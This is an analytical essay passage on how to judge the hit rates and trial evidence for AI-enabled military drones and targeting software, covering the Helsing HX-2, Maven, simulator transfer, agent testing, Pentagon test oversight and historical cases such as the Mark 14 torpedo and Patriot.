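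The Ukrainian figure also reached the public through a leak, and accounts differ on what it counts. POLITICO wrote that the drone "reached" its target in five of 14 deployments, while Militarnyi wrote that it hit the target. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* describes five deployments that had the intended effect. These are three different stages of the kill chain. POLITICO also says the rate covers "evaluated missions", so it may leave out other missions, and outsiders can't tell whether those went better or worse.

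According to POLITICO, most of the failures had technical causes, such as unstable video and difficulty acquiring targets, and were not due to Russian countermeasures. Defence24 blames Russian jamming in its opening lines, but it also reports that the drones had a fixed camera without zoom, which forced operators to fly dangerously close to identify anything. Officials and the company replied that the data came from an earlier configuration. That is plausible, and it makes the figure less useful for judging the drones Germany is buying now. POLITICO found the documents unclear on whether Germany would get the same variant.

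The drones at the front may also have lacked the AI. According to Kyiv Post's retelling of a Bloomberg investigation, a German Defence Ministry presentation from November 2025 said that both Helsing models meant for Ukraine lacked the components for all three promised functions: mid-flight guidance, final-approach guidance, and visual target acquisition. If the 14 drones were built that way, their hit rate measures how well a piloted drone with a poor camera performs, and an analyst can learn almost nothing from it about Helsing's target recognition.

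Helsing sent hardware and software engineers to help the American soldiers in Lithuania. It isn't certain who counted the hits. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* credits the result to the U.S. Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, but the remarks it quotes from him are about jamming and reconnaissance and include no hit count. Großwald reports 17 sorties, while Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) reports 17 engagements. Miller said that soldiers also used the drone for reconnaissance, so it would be a little surprising if all 17 flights had ended in an attack. If the 17 include only flights that ended in an attack, the hit rate leaves out any drone that was lost or turned back earlier.

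Counting near-misses as successes can also change the hit rate. In Lithuania, counting the two near-misses would turn 15 of 17 into another perfect score. Welt counted both when it reported "hits or near-hits" in about 40 percent of one Ukrainian unit's missions. IMI, which quotes the passage, doesn't name the drone model. The value of a near-miss depends on the target. A warhead of a few kilograms that explodes beside a truck may wreck it, but a tank would probably survive.

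### The drones that did not launch

The worst reported figure is from the German presentation, which, according to Kyiv Post, stated that only 25 percent of HX-2s could launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Militarnyi attributes the tests to the 1st Separate Center for Unmanned Aviation Systems and adds that three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult. Helsing denied that the failure rate on take-off was high, and a ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved the presentation.

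Nothing published shows that the HX-2's two poor rates, 0.25 and 0.36, come from the same test, so it would be a mistake to multiply them and conclude that about one HX-2 in eleven hits a target (0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09).

If the 14 deployments included drones that never left the catapult, the 36 percent already includes the launch failures, and multiplying would count them twice. The two figures also could not describe the same 14 drones, because if only a quarter had launched, at most four would have flown, too few to score five hits. If all 14 were airborne, multiplying would still require evidence that the same version flew from the same catapults in both tests. Welt's figures are evidence against multiplying, because the unit with the 40 percent rate lost fewer than one drone in five to launch crashes, jamming and technical defects in flight combined.

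The 25 percent figure was also reported without the number of attempts. One successful launch in four attempts would give an interval of 1 to 81 percent, and ten in 40 would give 13 to 41 percent. An analyst should keep the figure separate and treat it as a sign that the catapults had serious problems in late 2025.

### Helsing's replies and the later record

Helsing (2026) responded to Bloomberg's story on 19 January, saying that Ukraine had successfully tested the HX-2 drone at the front and approved it for use there. It said that the unit that tested the drone had asked for more than 1,000 more, and that more than six units wanted to order it. Helsing reported hit rates at or very close to 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, but gave no rate for the front. Germany pays for the drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing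 drones after test problems* (2026), so a request costs a Ukrainian unit little. Ukrainska Pravda also quotes the company calling the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" and saying that it was too early to draw conclusions. If so, it was also too early to call the front-line tests a success, unless success meant only that Ukraine had approved the drone.

A crew's hit rate can depend heavily on which attempts are counted. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (July 2026) describes a reporter's visit to a crew near Pokrovsk. At the first launch, the motor failed to start. On the next try, the drone took off, but the crew aborted the mission after clouds came in and the pilot had trouble navigating. On a later deployment, after the reporter had left, the crew hit a truck and kept the video. The crew therefore had one hit in three attempted launches,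 two flights, or one attack, for a hit rate of 33, 50 or 100 percent.

The crew's commander told DW that the HX-2 could pick out targets by itself and fly on autonomously once the pilot had confirmed one, but that, like most drones, it was vulnerable to electronic warfare. The soldiers had found other shortcomings they would not make public. Their senior sergeant recalled that Helsing's earlier HF-1 had also started badly but hit more than half of its targets in the area after the company improved it, so a similar improvement in the HX-2 is plausible. Helsing told DW that its drones had not yet flown at the front in large enough numbers for a basic assessment, and it did not answer a question in April about the current hit rate.

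Later claims are much more favourable, but none includes the number of shots. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* reports that soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade told the state outlet UNITED24 that about 80 percent of launched drones hit. The soldiers attributed the other 20 percent to bad catapult launches or severe signal loss, so they seem to have counted every attempt. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry source who said in October 2026 that Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025.

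The source's number is compatible with Helsing's earlier statements only if nearly all of those missions took place in 2026, most of them probably since the spring. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express's caution that independent sources can hardly check the claim yet. If it is true, however, a small sample no longer justifies an imprecise estimate of the hit rate. With 2,000 recorded missions and a hit rate of 80 percent, the interval would extend less than two percentage points either way.

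Helsing also told Rozouvan that the HX-2 had achieved a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of trials with the Portuguese army that ended on 14 October. Some targets were moving, and satellite navigation was completely jammed up to the point of impact. Those are demanding conditions, but nobody can apply the 3/*n* rule without knowing the number of shots. A perfect score from ten shots would still allow a failure rate as high as about 26 percent, and one from 50 shots would allow a rate as high as about 6 percent.

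CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that the German armed forces announced in November that the HX-2 and the Virtus had both passed trials with live warheads. The trials had to show that the drones hit reliably and that the warhead worked at the target, which fills the gap left by Munster, but the announcement did not give the number of shots or hits. Later that month, German troops in Lithuania hit tank targets with both drones, fitted with inert warheads, according to InternetUA's *Зі штучним інтелектом. Німецька армія випробовувала у Литві два нові види безпілотників-камікадзе* (2026), which also gives no count. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that Germany's firm orders still cover only munitions for the qualification tests, because parliament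 allows series purchases only after the drones have passed.

### How many shots it takes to tell 90 percent from 70

The German tender that POLITICO saw was for 4,350 HX-2s. If all of them flew, a true hit rate of 90 percent would mean 870 more hits than a rate of 70 percent, so it is worth paying to find out which rate is closer to the truth. A trial of 17 shots is too small for this. To give a 70 percent weapon at most a 5 percent chance of passing, testers must require 16 hits out of 17, and a 90 percent weapon would then fail about half the time. The 15 hits in Lithuania were one short of that requirement.

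The table below gives the smallest trials that do better. The first two number columns are for showing that a single weapon's true rate is above 70 percent, with the same 5 percent limit. The last column is for comparing two weapons, or two versions of one, with Fisher's test when their true rates are 90 and 70 percent. The comparison takes far more shots because both results are uncertain. All the figures assume independent shots in the same conditions, so a trial in which failures come in clusters needs more. Even the largest single-weapon trial would use less than 1 percent of the planned German purchase.

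| Chance of recognising the 90% weapon | Shots, one weapon against a 70% standard | Hits needed to pass | Shots for each of two weapons compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 14 | 13 | about 40 |
| At least 80% | 28 | 24 | about 70 |
| At least 90% | 37 | 31 | about 90 |
| At least 95% | 41 | 34 | about 110 |

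## How far test conditions resemble combat

Firing more shots gives a better estimate of a weapon's hit rate under the conditions of the trial, but not under any others. After a thousand shots on a sunny range, a buyer would know the hit rate in those conditions to within about three percentage points but would still have to guess how the weapon performs in fog. With ordinary equipment the guess is often safe, since a motor that runs at minus five degrees will probably run at minus seven. Machine-learning models are less predictable, because a change that a person would hardly notice can make one fail.

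### Why a system can pass a trial and fail in the field

The most common reason a model performs worse in combat than in tests is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested the model and the data it receives in use. Training does not ensure that a model relies on the features a person would use. If most of the tanks in the training images stand on sand or grass, the model may come to depend partly on the contrast between vehicle and background. It will then do well on test images from the same collection but lose accuracy when snow changes the contrast.

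The U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared its analysts with Maven, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven's image-analysis work. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and the analysts 84 percent, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 percent in snow. The software has changed a great deal since then, but these are still the most recent public results.

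A single accuracy figure hides such drops because it averages over whatever mixture of conditions the testers chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 90 percent of the time on clear ground and 30 percent of the time in snow. If 5 percent of the test images show snow, it scores 87 percent. On a front where half the images show snow, the same model would score 60 percent. An analyst needs the accuracy for each condition, not just the 87 percent, to work out the average for the expected theatre and season.

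An enemy can also cause a distribution shift on purpose. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect people while Marines walked around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected from 300 metres away, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. Newer models have learned from far more varied images, so they might detect people hiding under a box. But the Marines beat the system without any technical knowledge, simply by behaving oddly, and armed forces have published little since then on how current models cope with deliberate disguise.

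Confidence scores may not warn operators when detection software encounters something unlike its training data. Most detection software attaches a score to each object it finds, and the score is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the detections scored at 90 percent are correct. However, a typical model computes the score by comparing how well an image fits each category it has learned, so a high score can mean only that "missile launcher" fits better than "truck", even if the image resembles nothing in the training data.

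Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported in December 2021 on an experimental target-recognition program that had worked well with a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. With images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence stayed at 90 percent. An operator relying on that score would have expected 10 errors in 100 detections, when about 75 were wrong. A rule that sent only low-scoring detections to a human would have let nearly all of these errors through. This was one test of an early program, but it shows why testers should check confidence scores as well as accuracy in each condition.

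Even a realistic test measures only one version of the software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force flew AI pilots on 21 test flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. A single success rate for all 21 flights would have combined results from very different programs. Most updates are improvements, but retraining can make a model better at recognising tanks and worse at recognising trucks. Developers can catch this by rerunning a fixed set of old cases on every new version, but they have less and less time to do so. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release.

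The last problem is how people decide whether to act on a system's output. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries were running in a largely automatic mode, which Kane and Chaudhry say had led their crews to trust the system unconditionally. Too little trust is also a problem. In DARPA tests several years ago, at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

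Based on the 2024 Maven figures, a staff that accepted every identification would have been right 60 percent of the time, and one that ignored them all would have been right 84 percent of the time. Analysts using Maven would beat 84 percent only if they could tell which of its identifications were wrong. Testers therefore have to measure staff and software together, and count how often people accept a wrong output or overrule a correct one. In 2026 the Army was developing an eight-hour course for Maven operators (U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). That is probably enough time to learn the interface, but hardly enough to learn where the detections tend to fail.

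### What a realistic trial contains

A demonstration shows that something is possible, while a trial estimates how often it will work against an opponent. The Army's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, was closer to a demonstration. Soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open on an Army base in North Carolina, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That was a reasonable way to check that data could travel from a satellite to the troops. But armies use inflatable tanks as decoys, so a trial would have needed to test whether the algorithm could tell them from real tanks.

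| | Demonstration | Realistic trial |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing side | Absent, or following a script | Free to hide, disguise itself and cheat, and rewarded for beating the system |
| Terrain and weather | A range the developers know | Places and seasons absent from the training data |
| Radio and satellite navigation | Working, or jammed as agreed beforehand | Jammed when and how the opposing team likes |
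| Crew | The manufacturer's engineers | Ordinary soldiers with standard training |
| Pass mark | Chosen afterwards, or never | Fixed in writing before the first launch |
| Published result | The best runs | Every attempt |

Testers can only choose unfamiliar terrain if they know what the developers trained on, and companies often treat that as a trade secret. Freeman and Wach (2023) hypothesize in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* that testers who can see the model need fewer samples, and fewer still if they can also see the algorithm and training data. The reduction could be large, because testers could concentrate their shots on gaps in the training data. Militaries should secure that access before signing a contract. CNAS recommends contract terms that make suppliers disclose which parts of a system use AI, since testers may otherwise not know there is a model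 to test.

Testers have to set the pass mark before the test because they could otherwise improve the result afterwards, by changing which launches and near-misses count or by trying several versions and reporting the best one. Suppose a weapon with a true hit rate of 70 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing. If a company enters five versions with that hit rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A written plan, held by someone outside the program, should specify the software version, the number of launches, the definition of a hit and the number of hits needed to pass.

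No army can afford to test every combination of conditions. With three kinds of terrain, three of weather, three levels of jamming, day and night, and targets with and without camouflage, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. Firing 37 shots in each, the number that would usually distinguish a 90 percent weapon from a 70 percent one, would take 3,996 munitions, nearly as many as the 4,350 HX-2s in the German tender. Testers instead change several conditions at once. Eighteen well-chosen combinations are enough for every pair of conditions, such as snow with heavy jamming, to occur together at least once, but they may miss a failure that needs three conditions together. Testers can also run the vision model cheaply on thousands of recorded images and save live munitions for testing the complete kill chain.

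Test ranges cannot reproduce some combat conditions. An annual report by the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) lists gaps in the ability to test long-range, networked kill chains in the open air. Wide-area jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones, so peacetime trials tend to use less of it than an enemy would.

Targeting software and planning tools need a different test design because they can't be scored by hits and misses. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* recommends what it calls uplift studies, which compare staffs doing the same task with and without the AI under degraded, realistic conditions. Speed alone is a poor measure of the AI's benefit. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment in 2025, software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human staff took about 16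 minutes to produce three, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. A fair comparison would count the usable plans from each side.

### Does success in a simulator carry over to the air?

Air combat is a good case for studying how far simulated results transfer to reality, because the same contest has taken place in both. In August 2020, in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a Heron Systems program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights. Five straight wins are consistent with a true win rate as low as 48 percent, and the result applies only to that pilot in that simulator.

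The simulated fight was easier for the program than a real one because the program received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to estimate from imperfect sensors. The program also won partly through head-on gun attacks. Safety rules forbid these in training because of the risk of collision, so the human had little practice against them. Combat has no such rule, so this advantage might carry over.

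Developers train such programs by reinforcement learning, running a huge number of simulated fights and rewarding whatever wins. If the simulated jet can turn slightly more tightly than the real one, training will favour tactics that depend on the extra turn. The program may then seem unbeatable in simulation but do worse in a real jet.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew under AI control against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard. DARPA called the test a success but did not disclose who won, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone*. The flight was good evidence that the software could manoeuvre safely close to another aircraft, which many engineers had doubted, but it gave outsiders no win rate to compare with the 5–0 result. In June 2025 Saab flew a Gripen E fighter under the control of Helsing's Centaur software against a crewed Gripen in exercises beyond visual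 range, and the American CCA flights of late 2026 added formation flying and a live missile launch, but none of these tests produced a public score.

Testers can check how far to trust a simulator by flying some of the simulated fights for real, with the same starting positions and rules, and comparing the results. Suppose the simulator predicts that the aircraft will win 80 percent of fights, and the testers repeat ten. If the aircraft wins five or fewer, they should doubt the simulator, because a true win rate of 80 percent would produce so few wins only about 3 percent of the time. But if the true rate were 60 percent, the aircraft would still win six or more about 63 percent of the time. Ten flights can therefore reveal a large error in the simulator's prediction, but usually not a moderate one.

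Testers cannot match simulated runs with live flights in the scenarios where simulators are most useful. Testers of the F-35 fighter used the Joint Simulation Environment to run fights against dense enemy defences that they could not reproduce in the open air, and DOT&E considered the simulator critical to an adequate test. The results depend on what intelligence agencies know about enemy radars and missiles, and nobody can check that by flying. An analyst can give a simulated result more weight if matched flights support it in easier scenarios and if it holds under pessimistic assumptions about the enemy. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. This would make rival products easier to compare, though any mistake in the tools would affect the results for all of them.

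### What readiness levels leave out

The nine technology readiness levels do not cover most of these problems. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the scale suits hardware, which tends to fail in predictable and repeatable ways. A model can reach level 7 by working in an operational environment and then fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also does not measure data quality or whether operators trust the system.

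Browne and Bailey would keep the staged approach but require an AI system to meet a minimum standard on five criteria. The system must act within the commander's intentions and rules (alignment), and test evidence must support people's trust in it (justified confidence). The program needs arrangements to monitor and update the model (governance), suitable training and test data (data readiness), and trained users with clear procedures (human readiness).

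The criticism of the old scale is convincing, and the scale would miss a failure like the one in the Air Force's missile test. The replacement is less useful to a forecaster. Browne and Bailey concede that how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement, and a system could pass all five gates without anyone publishing a hit rate. The criteria work better as questions to ask a seller than as a measure of effectiveness.

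### AI agents in command and control

Testing becomes harder still when software chooses its own steps, as AI agents do. These programs, usually built around a large language model, pursue a goal over many steps and decide as they go which tools and sources to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

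*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which are less likely to hold for AI agents. The assumptions fall into four groups: testers can specify the system's behaviour and inputs beforehand, the system stays the same, testers can predict how the whole system will behave from its parts, and a human supervisor can step in.

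An invented scenario shows why specifying behaviour is difficult. Testers cannot try every input, so they sort inputs into classes and sample from each. In the scenario, a planning agent proposes to move two units. One does maintenance, and moving it is harmless. The other protects the main attacking force, and the agent would move it an hour before the attack. Both proposals belong to the class "reassign a unit", so a tester who sampled only the first would pass the system.

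If an agent never recovers from a mistake, its chances of success at each step of a task multiply, as in a kill chain. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will then complete a 20-step task without error only about 67 percent of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, and one early error can cause several later ones, so testers have to run the whole task repeatedly instead of multiplying the success rates for each step. The same planning agent may also give two headquarters different plans for the same problem, so testers need to measure how widely its plans vary.

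An agent's memory makes its test results go out of date. In another scenario, an agent tracks shipping from one watch to the next and stores its own inferences alongside real observations. After some weeks it behaves differently from the agent that testers examined. The usual rule of retesting after an update does not apply, because nobody has installed a new version.

Richard and colleagues conclude that tests of agents can meet every procedural requirement and still not justify conclusions about how the agents will behave in the field. Tests could support narrower claims if the methods mature. Testers could confine an agent to a defined mission, judge its whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer, enforce limits in software while it runs, and measure how much its results vary between runs. The evidence would be valid only until a specified condition occurred, and a named person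 would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

This review of methods uses illustrative scenarios, so it cannot show how often a military agent would fail, but it does show which claims to distrust. "Agent Network improves targeting" is too broad for any available test. A testable claim would be that, in 100 replayed exercises with access to five named databases, the agents omitted a known no-strike site from their warnings no more than once. Public evidence of this kind is scarce. CSIS counted 8,208 studies benchmarking language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and found that only about 2 percent concerned defence, mostly cyberattacks and biosecurity. Two developers of the underlying models, OpenAI and Anthropic, also disclosed failures in their own evaluation programs in July 2026.

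### The case for learning in use

Many officers and technology companies would argue that if no test range resembles the front and every result goes out of date within months, a long test delays a useful tool and produces an accurate description of an obsolete version. They would rather give the software to troops early, watch what goes wrong and update it constantly.

Maven's history supports continuing to test and refine AI systems once they are in use. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week after its first combat trials began in late 2017, and the team kept refining it while special operations units used it. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) credits the later Maven Smart System to the repeated Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers and companies developed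 it together. The National Academies committee also wanted testing to continue throughout an AI system's life, and Kane and Chaudhry, who are otherwise critical, agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed should have gone long ago.

Some faults will appear only in use. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) gives an example in which drones mistake civilians for targets because of a traditional clothing pattern, but only when they see it from one particular angle. The testers were thorough and included the clothing, but they did not test that angle. Kwik argues that the first such accident may be unavoidable, but that repeats can be avoided if units report failures and commanders change how they use the system. He proposes this as a supplement to testing beforehand.

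The argument for early fielding depends on users finding out when the software is wrong. A drone crew usually sees whether its munition hit, so thousands of missions can produce a better estimate than any trial. A staff that receives a list of targets may not learn for months, if ever, that one was a school. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and used Maven to generate and prioritise targets. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody can tell how many of Maven's identifications were correct. The campaign therefore did not produce even the simple comparison that one Army corps had made two years earlier.

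Early use can also damage the trust it is supposed to build, because soldiers stop using a tool when it fails for no clear reason. For munitions, a short realistic trial followed by closely recorded use is probably better than years of testing. For targeting software, early fielding only makes sense if someone checks a random sample of its outputs afterwards. A country at peace cannot learn from its own combat, so its forces depend on repeated exercises against an opposing team.

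### Who checks independently

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office approves the armed services' test plans, watches the tests and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. POGO, a watchdog group, points out that the law requires operational testing before mass production.

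On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, saying a review had found redundant functions that "do not support operational agility or resource efficiency" (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*). He expected to save $300 million a year. Accounts of the cut's size differ because they start from different totals. The office had 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, and the order reduced them to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

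GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Remaining staff told the auditors they had more programs to cover, or programs in fields they did not know. Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare among the gaps, which could make it harder to judge drones that depend on radio links. The end of a support contract also cut off access to test data for about two months.

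DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173, according to an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which cites GAO. Some of the missing programs had been cancelled or merged, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. The gap is more serious in the fast-track route for rapid prototyping and fielding, where DOT&E covered only 15 of about 110 efforts in February 2026. Some DOT&E staff suspect that the services may use this route to avoid operational tests.

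The public can also see less. By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable in principle, but the reports had already been public for years, and POGO found them still reachable by direct link on 17 August and saved copies. Before 2025, the absence of a critical DOT&E report on a large American program was mild evidence that its tests had gone well. Now it may only mean that nobody examined the tests or published the findings.

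The office has had a Senate-confirmed director, Amy Henninger, since March 2026, and in June it was reviewing its staffing and workload. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for an AI testing sandbox, an AI evaluation team and a committee on AI oversight, all of which Congress had authorised. They also say that the Pentagon relies heavily on benchmarks supplied by the vendors.

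Other countries tend to have less separation between buyer and tester. In Germany and France, the agencies that buy weapons also run the main test centres. In Britain, the private company QinetiQ runs many of the ranges under contract to the Ministry of Defence. Parliaments and auditors apply some outside pressure. The German parliament, for example, attached a condition to series orders of the HX-2 and Virtus.

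Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, many states must also review whether the law would prohibit a new weapon. Reviewers need some evidence of how predictably a system behaves, so a review may reveal faults. But reviews are meant to determine whether a weapon is lawful, not how often it hits, and states rarely publish the results. Kwik notes that lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers decision-support software, so a program that only proposes targets may reach a headquarters without one.

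## How earlier guided weapons performed against their peacetime estimates

Good tests and independent testers reduce the uncertainty about a new weapon, but an analyst still has to estimate how much worse it will do against an enemy who fights back. The best evidence comes from older weapons that went through both tests and a war. A weapon's test-to-war ratio is its success rate in war divided by its success rate in tests, with success counted the same way in both. A munition that hits with 90 percent of launches on the range and 45 percent at the front has a ratio of 0.5. Enough similar weapons with known ratios form a reference class, a set of past cases that gives a starting estimate for a new weapon.

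Few ratios of wartime performance to peacetime estimates are available. Armed forces often went to war without a written estimate, or with one that measured something else. Several famous "estimates" are claims that officials or companies made during or after the fighting. Checking those claims shows how exaggerated such figures can be, but not how accurate peacetime forecasts were.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

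American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14, a torpedo whose secret magnetic exploder was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and go off beneath the keel, where the hull has no armour. In May 1926 a torpedo carrying the exploder sank an old submarine. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, reports that the Bureau never ran another destructive test of the exploder before the war. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, counts two live shots, one of which failed. One success in two attempts gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 99 percent for the exploder's success rate. Neither history mentions a predicted hit rate, and both describe only a general confidence that the torpedo was ready.

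In 45 attacks during the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon fired at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes and sank three ships, according to a television documentary that Matthews draws on. Crews reported that torpedoes passed under their targets, exploded early or hit without exploding. An expert sent by the Bureau to Pearl Harbor blamed the crews.

The torpedo had three separate faults, and each concealed the next. It ran about ten feet too deep. Engineers had mounted the depth control where it misread the water pressure, and they checked it with a recorder that misread the pressure in the same way, so their readings matched. Testers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which would have exposed the error, but they discounted the net results when these differed from the recorder's. Practice torpedoes also carried a lighter head than the real warhead,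 and crews set them to pass under the target ship to avoid damage, so nobody noticed how far under they went. An early warning came in 1938, when torpedoes from a destroyer exercise off California came up with mud on their noses from water 90 feet deep, but the Bureau's investigator blamed mainly poor maintenance or rough handling.

In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired through fishing nets off Western Australia to measure the error in their running depth. U.S. submarines had already fired more than 800 in combat. Once the depth was corrected, premature explosions became obvious. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had tested the magnetic exploder almost entirely at one magnetic latitude, but the earth's magnetic field varies across the Pacific. Submariners thought about 10 percent of torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2 percent. In July 1943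 Admiral Nimitz ordered the magnetic feature switched off.

The ordinary contact exploder failed too. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* explains that a square hit was more likely to fail than a glancing one because it jammed the firing pin. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker with its opening salvos, then fired one torpedo after another at the stationary ship without another explosion. The Navy took 21 months of war to correct all three faults.

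Combat statistics looked good, so they did not speed this up. A report from mid-1943 listed more than 600 hits from about 1,800 torpedoes and only nine failures of the contact exploder. Some captains reported hits with over 60 percent of their torpedoes and others with under 10 percent, so it was easy to blame the captains. Wartime statistics can therefore be as misleading as test results if the people compiling them can't see what happened underwater.

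### Night bombers, early air-to-air missiles and Patriot

Britain's night bombers, which carried unguided bombs, are the classic case of crews wrongly believing that they had found their targets. The Butt Report of August 1941, written by a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, compared crews' reports with more than 600 photographs taken from their aircraft that June and July. Of the crews who reported attacking their target, about one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's smoky industrial heartland, the figure was one in ten. Crews navigated in the dark mostly by compass, speed and elapsed time, and they had no way of learning that they had bombed the wrong place.

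Of the weapons covered here, American air-to-air missiles of the 1960s come closest to providing a true ratio of combat to test hit rates. During Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, fighters launched 340 radar-guided Sparrows and scored 27 hits, or 8 percent. They launched 187 heat-seeking Sidewinders and scored 29, or 16 percent. These counts come from *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, by the Washington think tank CSBA. Histories of the air war usually put the prewar test rates at around 70 percent for the Sparrow and 65 percent for the Sidewinder, which would make the ratios about 0.11 and 0.24. Even if the Sparrow had hit only 40 percent of the time in tests, its ratio would still be 0.2.

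The tests had mostly used targets that flew high and straight, like bombers, but the targets over Vietnam were small fighters that turned hard. Pilots also usually had to identify an aircraft by eye before shooting, which kept them from using the Sparrow's long range. Part of the gap may come from how hits were counted. The "hits" are probably aircraft shot down, and pilots sometimes fired two missiles at one aircraft, so each pair could count as at most one success.

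The Patriot air-defence system had no well-known peacetime figure for shooting down ballistic missiles. Its famous number dates from the 1991 Gulf War, when President George H. W. Bush told workers at the factory that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles it had engaged. The Army later claimed success in about 70 percent of engagements over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel. In 1992 GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. In many of the others, nobody had collected evidence either way, so the remaining 91 percent can't all be counted as failures. The Iraqi missiles tended to break up as they fell, scattering debris around the warhead, so a Patriot that exploded near a fragment could look like a success from the ground.

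Patriot also had a software failure that no ordinary firing trial would have revealed. One battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours without a restart, and a small rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. As a result, the battery looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers.

### What GAO found in the 1991 air campaign

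The most detailed public comparison of weapon claims with results from a single war covers the 43-day bombing campaign of the 1991 Gulf War. Senator David Pryor and Representative John Dingell asked GAO whether contractors' claims were accurate, particularly about stealth. The auditors worked from July 1992 to December 1995. They published a short summary, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), and then a much fuller version, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), after the Pentagon declassified about 85 percent of the secret material.

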